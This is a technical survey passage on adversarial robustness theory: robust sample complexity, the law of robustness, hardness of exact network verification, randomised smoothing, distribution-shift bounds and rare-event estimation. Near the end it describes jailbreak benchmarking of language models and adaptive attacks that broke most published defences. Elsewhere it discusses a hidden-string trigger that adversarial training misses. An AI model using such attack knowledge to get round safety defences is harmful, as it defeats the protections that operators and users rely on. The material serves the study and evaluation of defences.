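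Montasser's proof fixes a rule $\varphi$ that assigns one allowed perturbation to every input. Replacing each $x$ by $\varphi(x)$ turns the problem into ordinary learning with a class of VC dimension at most $d$, so classical theory bounds the error. The bound holds for every rule, including the one that assigns each input the perturbation on which the most minimisers err. A vote errs at $z$ only if at least half of the minimisers err there, so its robust risk is at most twice the quantity on the left. The argument fails for a single minimiser because the worst rule against it depends on its training sample.

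Montasser, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that if no perturbation set has more than $k$ members, a single robust minimiser succeeds without a vote, using about $d\log k/\varepsilon$ examples. Digital images have finite perturbation sets, but the $\log k$ factor, which voting removes, can be large. If an adversary may move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps in either direction, there are $17^{3072}$ possible versions of the image and $\ln k$ is about 8,700.

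Hanneke and Shaeiri also show that a proper learner succeeds when the class has a finite projection number. This is the smallest $k$ such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share $1/k$ of them dissent. A proper robust learner then needs about $(k\,d\log k+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The merged class on which every proper learner fails must therefore have an infinite projection number.

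### Calls to the minimiser that data cannot replace

Running the minimiser on all $2^n$ subsets is impossible for any realistic sample, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser's version calls the minimiser on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ times. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

Montasser also proves that this number of calls cannot be reduced in general, even with more data. For every $d$ and every sample size, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least 1/3, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. For $d=10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls, whereas in ordinary learning three calls and a majority vote achieve the optimal rate.

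The smallest case, with $d=1$ and $d^*=3$, shows how this happens. After two calls, the learner has two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The construction contains two inputs that $f_1$ labels "no" and $f_2$ labels "yes", while every other classifier labels the first "yes" and the second "no". If the robust classifier the learner is looking for is one of these others, the outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$ don't show which input it labels "yes". The construction contains many shuffled copies of these inputs, so training examples reveal the right order only for copies that have already appeared.

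This limit applies to learners that can access the class only by calling the minimiser. The constructed classes are also extreme. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is roughly equal to $d$, and for networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in $d$.

### A problem where robustness does cost more data

An earlier result seems to contradict the new rates. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of inputs with $p$ coordinates each. Every input is its class's mean plus Gaussian noise, and one mean is the negative of the other. At a suitable noise level, a single example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. But if an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to $r$, any learner needs at least on the order of $r^2\sqrt{p}/\log p$ examples. With fewer, its expected robust risk is close to one half, about the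 same as always predicting the same class.

Suppose each input has 3,072 coordinates, each with mean $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class and noise of standard deviation 4.8. A learner can use one example as a template and assign new inputs to its class if they correlate positively with it. The ordinary error is about 1%, because the noise in the template largely cancels out over thousands of coordinates. An adversary who can shift each coordinate by 0.5 can raise the error to about 99% by pushing every coordinate against the template, including its noise. Using the average of 14 examples as the template reduces the error under the same attack to about 1%.

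These results are compatible because the 2026 rates are distribution-free, meaning that they give the number of examples that is enough for even the least favourable $D$. Linear classifiers through the origin in 3,072 dimensions have VC dimension 3,072, so the guarantees for ordinary and robust learning both require a multiple of $3{,}072/\varepsilon$ examples. The Gaussian problem needs far fewer examples than that for both kinds of learning, but the reduction is much larger for ordinary learning. Robustness therefore does not worsen the rate in the worst case over distributions, but it may still multiply the number of examples needed on a particular distribution.

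The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues consider a second problem in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Handwritten digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, and adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the number of digits Schmidt and colleagues needed for robust training.

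The proof of their Gaussian lower bound uses only one fixed perturbation per class. The bound therefore also applies to a distribution shift that moves all inputs of a class in the same direction, even if no adversary is reacting to the classifier.

In practice, robust training overfits badly. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and it classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite 2020 work by Rice, Wong and Kolter showing that further adversarial training can keep lowering the robust training loss while robust performance on new data gets worse.

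The new theorems neither predict this overfitting nor rule it out. Networks with millions of weights can have VC dimensions in the millions, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a bound of $18d/n$ would be vacuous. Adversarial training also produces a single classifier, for which no such bound holds in general. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce the overfitting.

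### What the optimal rates assume

The learner must know the perturbation sets, because the minimiser searches them during training. A vote trained against small changes in pixel values has no guarantee against rotated photographs. The rates are worst cases over perturbation sets, and a particular adversary may make learning much easier. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme example of an adversary who can replace any input with any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can then be robust, so if a robust classifier exists, one example is enough to find it, even when the class has infinite VC dimension. Nobody has yet found a simple quantity that gives the optimal sample size for every combination of class and perturbation sets.

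The hypothesis class must also contain a robust classifier. In the agnostic case, the learner's robust risk comes close to $R^*$, the lowest in the class, so if every classifier in the class has a robust risk of at least 40%, the theorem does not guarantee a risk below 40%. Whether $R^*$ can be low for natural images depends on how well separated the image categories are, which the theorem does not address.

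Finally, the counting proof needs the minimiser to return classifiers that are right on all perturbations of the examples in their subsets. Adversarial training searches for bad perturbations with an attack that may miss some. If it misses one, a classifier can be wrong at a witness $z_i$ even though its subset includes example $i$, and the bound on $q$ no longer follows. For example, if every network in a vote had the same hidden string and the training attack never found it, the vote would have it too, and its robust risk would be 100% regardless of the number of examples.

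## What robustness costs in model size, computation and accuracy

The optimal rates require a class that contains a robust classifier, which can mean a very large model. They also require finding every harmful perturbation, which in some cases no known method can do in reasonable time. Robustness can also lower ordinary accuracy.

### Smooth fits need large models

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of distance in its input. Suppose a network outputs a score of $+1$ for "cat" and $-1$ for "dog". If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, an attacker must move an input by at least $2/L$ to change the score from $+1$ to $-1$, so a small constant implies robustness. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant.

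Their proof takes one fixed function $f$ and asks how likely it is to fit random data. Let there be $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, scaled to a typical length of about 1, with labels from fair coin tosses. The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean on most inputs:

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\bigr]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

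where $c$ is a constant, equal to 1 for Gaussian data. The mean cannot be close to both $+1$ and $-1$, so $f$ takes at least one of these values with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. About half of the labels require that value, so the chance that $f$ fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a class of $N$ functions, the chances add up to at most

$$N e^{-nd/L^2} = \exp\!\left(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

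This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.

The full theorem assumes a squared error at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, rather than a perfect fit. The noise level is the error that even the best possible prediction would have. The lower bound on $L$ is then roughly $\varepsilon/100$ times the expression above, so only orders of magnitude matter here. For a model with $p$ parameters of bounded size, $\log N$ is about $p$ times a logarithmic factor, because rounding the parameters slightly barely changes the model. A smooth fit, with $L$ around 1, therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, while about $n$ are usually enough just to fit the labels. Placing a smooth bump at every training point gives such a smooth fit with $n(d+1)$ parameters, so the law is close to the best possible.

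CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The effective dimension may be much lower than the number of pixel values, because photographs fill only a small part of the space. Assuming an effective dimension in the thousands, Bubeck and Sellke speculate that a robust model for ImageNet's 14 million photographs would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people had trained robustly had at most about a billion. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce $nd$ to 560 million, although data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions.

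A large model may still not be robust. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues showing that one family of models, random features, is non-robust at every size.

### What a bit budget rules out

The quantity $\log N$ is also a description length, because $\log N$ nats are enough to specify one function from a known list of $N$. The law therefore also applies to a limit on how much information a model stores from its training sample. If the limit is $B$ nats, a fit to noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{nd/B}$, so no fit can be smooth when $B$ is far below $nd$.

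Guaranteeing an expected generalisation gap of at most $G$ required a budget of $2nG^2$ nats. Substituting this into the law cancels $n$ and gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{d/2}/G$. For 3,072 dimensions and a gap of 10 percentage points, this is 392, which would let the score change from $+1$ to $-1$ over half a percent of a typical input's length. A model therefore seems unable to have both a small guaranteed gap and robustness.

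But the tight budget excludes smooth fits to noise only because it excludes all fits to noise. No model's population risk is below the noise level, so a training error that is $\varepsilon$ below the noise level means a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and the budget rules this out on average if $G$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The law does not apply to a model that ignores the noise, such as a constant function, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero and stores nothing about the sample.

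The law therefore matters for budgets between about $n\varepsilon^2$ and $nd\varepsilon^2$ nats, which are enough to memorise noise but not to do so smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping, which ends training once the error reaches the noise level, could avoid the need for a large model, and that 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter support this. Distilling a large network into a small one does not help unless the large one is exponentially large. Peter reports that, for networks that keep only some of their connections, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) use an effective parameter count that includes the mutual information between the choice of connections and the training data.

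### Where the law applies

The labels must be noisy, since otherwise a small class might contain a smooth classifier that fits all the data. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. Peter shows that a weaker condition, which allows heavier tails, gives the same rate as long as the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most $61n$. Beyond that point his guarantee weakens, and the minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit drops from about $nd$ to about $n\sqrt{d}$. For CIFAR-10, that is a drop from 154 million to 2.8 million.

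Without any such condition, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the Lipschitz constant, for any distribution on a bounded region and any model size. This bound is very weak in high dimensions. For 14 million inputs, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.5 in 40 dimensions and 1.005 in 3,072.

A large Lipschitz constant also means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data and still have an exponentially small average squared slope, so the law does not show that typical inputs are vulnerable. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier's stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Its bound applies to classes with $\log N\ge n$ in which every classifier has a population risk of at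 least $\varepsilon$. If a classifier's training error is $\varepsilon$ below the lowest population risk in the class, its stability is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N/(nd)}/\varepsilon$ or $1/\sqrt d$, whichever is larger.

On a single isoperimetric cloud of data, this adds little. Any classifier that regularly assigns both labels has a stability of order $1/\sqrt d$ there, however many parameters it has, because the distance to its boundary is a smooth function, which hardly varies on such data. Extra parameters can make such a classifier more stable only if the classes form separate clouds, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to that case. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with network width.

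*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust generalisation. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, a model's training error is 0.04, and an adversary can change its output by at most 0.1. Every training residual then grows by at most 0.1, so the robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{0.04}+0.1)^2=0.09$. The robust error on new data is at least the noise level, 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look robust on its training data and do much worse on new data.

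More and colleagues then ask how steep the functions in a class must be for such a gap to occur. Over the whole class, the required steepness is again of order $n^{1/d}$, but for functions with low robust loss it also depends on the perturbation size. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so the link between model size and robust generalisation is still missing. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that their vote over many classifiers may act as a kind of extra model size, but they do not prove an equivalence.

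A more optimistic result concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a one-layer model with a simplified, linear form of attention. If the distribution of tasks shifts by a distance $\rho$, they bound the extra error by roughly

$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N},$$

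where $m$ is the size of an attention head and $N$ is now the number of examples in the prompt. They infer that the tolerable shift grows as $\sqrt m$. This follows only while the first term dominates, because the second does not shrink as $m$ grows. Their tests on 21 real language models gave only qualitative support.

### Checking a network exactly

To measure a network's robust training error, a tester must decide for each training example whether any allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A fast general method for verifying them could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

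We can rewrite one such problem, 3-SAT, as a question about robustness. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Each variable gets one pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The image starts out grey, with every pixel at one half, and the adversary can set each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1.

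For each clause, one ReLU computes $\max(0,\,1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3)$, where each $\ell$ is a pixel's value, or one minus that value if the clause negates it. When every pixel is black or white, the result is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network sums these results and adds a penalty of $\min(x,1-x)$ for each pixel $x$. The penalty takes one more ReLU per pixel and is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. The network outputs "dog" if the total is below one half and "cat" otherwise.

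The network labels the grey image "cat" because the penalties alone add up to $n/2$. If the formula has a solution, the adversary can set the pixels to that solution, which makes the total zero and changes the answer to "dog". If the formula has no solution, rounding every pixel of any image to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false. Undoing the rounding lowers that clause's output by no more than it adds in penalties, so the total is always at least 1 and the answer stays "cat". The network is therefore robust at the grey image exactly when the formula has no solution.

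Many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every method for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c>0$. Since the network has one pixel per variable, exact verification would take exponential time in the number of pixels. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The stronger hypothesis SETH, which concerned clauses of any fixed length, is also false.

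| Claim | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification has no polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Exact verification takes $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ pixels | ETH | Loses this support |
| No method does much better than trying $2^n$ images | SETH | Loses this support |
| Some robust classifiers are infeasible to compute | A secure pseudorandom generator exists | Unaffected |
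| Robust learning can take $d^*$ calls to the minimiser (Montasser) | None, but the learner can access the class only through such calls | Unaffected |

Fortnow stresses that the implications of the two hypotheses can be true even though the hypotheses are false. Verification may still take exponential time for a different reason. A ReLU network can simulate any logic circuit, and the usual translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. The new algorithm saves time relative to this larger number of variables, but it may save none relative to the number of pixels.

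It also has no practical effect on verification. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

### A robust classifier that nobody can run

Robust learning can be infeasible even when ordinary learning is trivial and data are unlimited. The following example adapts an idea from Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2018). Each input has 3,072 numbers. The first is 0.1 for a cat and $-0.1$ for a dog, and each of the others is $+1$ or $-1$. For cats, these other numbers come from coin tosses. For dogs, a pseudorandom generator computes them from a random 256-bit seed. The generator is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from coin tosses.

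An ordinary classifier only has to read the first number to be right every time. An adversary who can shift every number by up to 0.2 can set the first number to zero but cannot make a $+1$ look like a $-1$. A robust classifier therefore exists, since rounding the other numbers and trying all $2^{256}$ seeds would still give the right answer practically every time. But any efficient classifier with a robust accuracy noticeably above one half would break the generator. More examples would not help, because the learner can already produce as many as it likes.

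This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but it does not depend on ETH. Security here rules out only polynomial-time attacks, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is slower than that. The algorithm does limit the security of very simple generators. If each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, finding the seed is a satisfiability problem with short clauses, so an attack no longer takes exponential time in the seed's length.

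### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the model problem of Tsipras and colleagues, used above to illustrate fragile features, robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data and computing power. Its strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and an adversary may shift each of its 3,071 weak features by 0.1.

Without an attack, 5% of cats have a strong feature that indicates "dog" and weak features that look like a cat's. An attack can make 95% of dogs look the same, because shifting their weak features by 0.1 gives those features exactly the distribution of a cat's. A classifier that answers "cat" for such inputs gets those cats right and those dogs wrong, and the same conflict arises with the labels swapped. A classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most $(0.95/0.05)\,\delta = 19\delta$. If its ordinary accuracy is 99%, its robust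 accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The conflict depends on the size of the shift. If the adversary can shift each weak feature by only 0.02, averaging the weak features gives 99.7% ordinary accuracy and 95.2% robust accuracy, both at least as high as the strong feature's.

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes seem to be far enough apart for some classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the trade-off in practice would come from failing to find that classifier, because of the training methods or too little data. In the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, putting more weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy for two networks on CIFAR-10.

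### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that minimise the average worst-case loss on the sample:

$$\min_w \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{z\in U(x_i)}\ell(w,z,y_i).$$

For each batch of examples, adversarial training searches the perturbation sets for altered inputs with a high loss, usually in several gradient steps, then updates the weights to lower the loss on those inputs. With ten search steps, an update takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider this the most successful method in practice, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search may miss the worst perturbation. They add that many other heuristic defences were later broken by stronger attacks or by attacks adapted to a particular defence.

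Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without searching. Take any classifier $h$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, and let the smoothed classifier return the answer that $h$ gives most often. Suppose $h$ answers "cat" for a share $p>1/2$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, that share falls at most to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

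where $\Phi(t)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. The worst case is a flat boundary, as in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The share stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the answer cannot change within that radius. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times 2.33=1.16$.

On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, this certificate holds even if an attacker turns any single value from black to white. It does not cover the usual benchmark attack, which may change all 3,072 values by 8/255 each and so move the image a distance of 1.74. Covering that distance would need $p=99.975\%$. Even if the network gave the same answer on 10,000 noisy copies, this would show with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.60. The same answer on 100,000 copies would raise the radius to 1.9, but would require running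 the network 100,000 times for one image.

A certificate covers one input and one perturbation set, and it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get an unlimited certificate for every dog. Smoothing can repair some flaws in the two classifiers from earlier sections, but not others. It stops the hidden string from working, because the noise scrambles the pixels' last bits and almost no noisy copy contains the string.

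Smoothing does not remove the corner-pixel classifier's flaw. Red and yellow differ by 1 in the pixel's green value, and noise with $\sigma=0.5$ makes a yellow corner look red in only 16% of the noisy copies. If the underlying classifier $c$ gives the same answers under noise, the majority vote is still wrong on 99% of photographs with a yellow corner, and each of these wrong answers has a valid certificate of radius 0.5.

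### Most perturbations instead of all

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes probabilistic robustness, an intermediate guarantee under which an example counts as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a share $\tau$ of perturbations drawn at random from $U(x)$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes a worst-case requirement, except that errors on perturbations with zero probability of being drawn still don't count.

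This weaker requirement can remove the conflict with accuracy. Suppose each weak feature in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues shifts up or down by 0.1 at random. The shifts nearly cancel in the average of 3,071 features. For 99.4% of inputs, a classifier that uses this average is still right on at least 99% of the random shifts, although an adversary could reduce its accuracy to 0.3%.

Testing also takes little computation. If 299 random perturbations of an input produce no error, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its perturbations do. The hidden-string classifier would pass any such test, since a random change almost never produces the string. The guarantee is therefore suited to blur, noise and other accidental changes rather than to an informed attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random.

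### Measured robustness

Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from the trend that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer show their original class.

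These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and can certify, is a lower limit. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% in 2019 for changes of length up to 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly shifts each colour value by a third of one brightness step.

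Language models have no agreed perturbation set. The wording, language or context of a request can change without changing its purpose, so there is no fixed set over which to certify a model or define its robust risk. Evaluators instead measure how often attacks succeed on a list of harmful requests. JailbreakBench, a benchmark in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses 100 requests in ten categories. An automated judge classifies each attack as a success or failure. Because these judges make mistakes, the thesis compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts.

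Results on a fixed set of attacks can badly overstate protection. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

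## How far a change in the data can raise the error

A classifier's error rate can rise even when the classifier and the correct labels stay the same. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gets every blurred photograph wrong and every sharp one right, and 1% of the source's photographs are blurred. If a cheaper camera makes blurred photographs 50 times as common, the error rate rises from 1% to 50%.

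Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a target distribution $Q$ instead of the source distribution $D$, but the correct label for each input stays the same. How much the error can rise depends on how far $Q$ is from $D$, which theorists measure in several ways.

### Density ratios

Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, the number of times likelier an input $x$ is under $Q$ than under $D$. Weighting each source error by this ratio gives the target error. If the ratio never exceeds $\Lambda$, then

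$$L_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\bigr]\le \Lambda\,L_D(h).$$

With $\Lambda=50$, an error of 1% can rise to at most 50%. The blurred photographs reach this limit because the inputs that become 50 times more likely are exactly the ones the classifier gets wrong.

In high dimensions, $\Lambda$ can be enormous even when the change looks small. If an image had 3,072 independent values, and the probability of each could rise by at most 1% of its original level, the ratio for a whole image could reach $1.01^{3072}$, or about 19 trillion. If the target contains inputs that the source never produces, the ratio is infinite and no finite bound follows. The corner-pixel classifier failed on inputs of this kind, the photographs with a yellow corner.

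A small density ratio also helps little if no available classifier does well on the source. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, half labelled "yes" and half "no" in no particular pattern, and the source produces them all equally often. The target produces only the inputs with one of the two labels, so $\Lambda=2$. Either "always yes" or "always no" is perfect on the target, but both have a 50% error on the source, so the bound is 100%, which is vacuous. To find out which is right, a learner needs an unlabelled target example that matches a labelled source example, and that takes on the order of a thousand of each. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about the two distributions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled target examples,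 which are often much easier to obtain.

### Ignoring very rare events

One new photograph in a billion is enough to make the density ratio infinite. The weight ratio avoids this problem by considering only sets of inputs $E$ that have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ under the target:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\;Q(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{D(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

If a classifier's target error is at least $\varepsilon$, the set of inputs it gets wrong has target probability at least $\varepsilon$, so its source error is at least $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$. A source error below $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ therefore guarantees a target error below $\varepsilon$.

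For example, suppose one in a thousand target photographs comes from a camera absent from the source, and the rest follow the source distribution. The weight ratio is 0.98 at $\varepsilon=5\%$, so a source error below 4.9% guarantees a target error below 5%. At $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ the weight ratio is zero, because the classifier could reach that target error by misclassifying every photograph from the new camera while making no errors on the source.

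*Domain adaptation* asks whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. Aaronson and colleagues prove that it can if the weight ratio is positive and some classifier in the class labels everything correctly. For a class of VC dimension $d$, a sample of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)}$$

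is enough for every classifier that fits it to have a target error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is the ordinary one with $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For thresholds, the same substitution in the strip-counting argument raises the requirement for 1% error from 369 examples to about 18,400 when the weight ratio is 1/50.

Aaronson and colleagues add that the weight ratio may well be zero in most cases of practical interest, and they then assume that source and target agree on the relevant features.

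### Measuring the shift in bits

Relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the target. It is therefore never more than $\ln\Lambda$, and is often much less. To relate it to error, take the change-of-measure inequality from the proof of the information bounds,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)\ge\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\ln\mathbb{E}_D[e^g],$$

and let $g$ equal $\lambda$ on inputs that the classifier gets wrong and zero on the rest. If the source error is $p$ and the target error is $q$, the right side becomes $\lambda q-\ln(1-p+pe^{\lambda})$. The best choice of $\lambda$ gives

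$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)\ge q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is called the two-outcome inequality because its right side distinguishes only between inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Equality holds when the shift makes every misclassified input $q/p$ times as likely and every correctly classified input less likely by a common factor.

Raising an error of 1% to 50% therefore takes a shift of only 1.61 nats (2.3 bits). Raising an error of one in a million to 50% takes 6.2 nats (9 bits). Reducing the original error by a factor of 10,000 thus increases the required shift by less than seven bits.

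Setting $q$ to one half shows that keeping the target error below 50% under every shift of $b$ bits requires a source error below about $4^{-(b+1)}$, which is exponentially small in $b$. A stricter limit on the target error requires a far smaller source error. Keeping the target error below 10% under every one-bit shift requires a source error of at most four in 100,000.

Shifts of more than 20 bits are easy to produce. If an image had 3,072 independent Gaussian values and the mean of each moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, the relative entropy would be 22 bits. Guaranteeing a target error below 50% would require a source error of about one in 100 trillion. That requirement covers the worst shift of that size, and a particular shift may do no harm. The classifier $c$, which does not use the corner pixel, keeps its 1% error when all corners turn yellow, although the relative entropy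 of that shift is infinite.

### How small an error testing can show

A classifier with error $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If a classifier makes no mistakes in about $3/\varepsilon$ independent trials, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its error is below $\varepsilon$. The table combines this rule with the two-outcome inequality.

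| Size of shift | Source error needed to keep target error below 50% | Clean trials needed to show this | Source error needed to keep target error below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 6.7% | 44 | $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| 5 bits | 0.024% | 12,300 | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| 10 bits | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 12.6 million | $3\times10^{-32}$ |
| 20 bits | $2.3\times10^{-13}$ | 13 trillion | $2\times10^{-62}$ |

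Testers can run millions of trials on some systems, so testing alone might cover a shift of 10 bits if a 50% error were acceptable. Beyond that, they need a way to estimate failure rates too low to observe.

### Estimating rarer failures

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this problem for language models, motivated partly by distribution shift. They asked how often small models with one to four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely next one when the input tokens were drawn independently from a specified distribution. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

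Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the rare output. It weights each input by how much more likely that input was under the original distribution, which keeps the average correct. The method depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, so it would almost certainly miss the hidden string. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating to rare values, which was less accurate in their tests.

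Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improve on this second approach by splitting a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine stages, each with about a one-in-ten chance given the one before. On the same benchmark, their estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier activation method. That method tends to overestimate, however, and did better under scoring rules that heavily penalise underestimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

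A language model can also fail at random on a fixed prompt, because it samples its answers. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times daily. To estimate the probability of such a failure, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel. At intervals, they copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead steers the model towards harmful answers and corrects the estimate for the steering.

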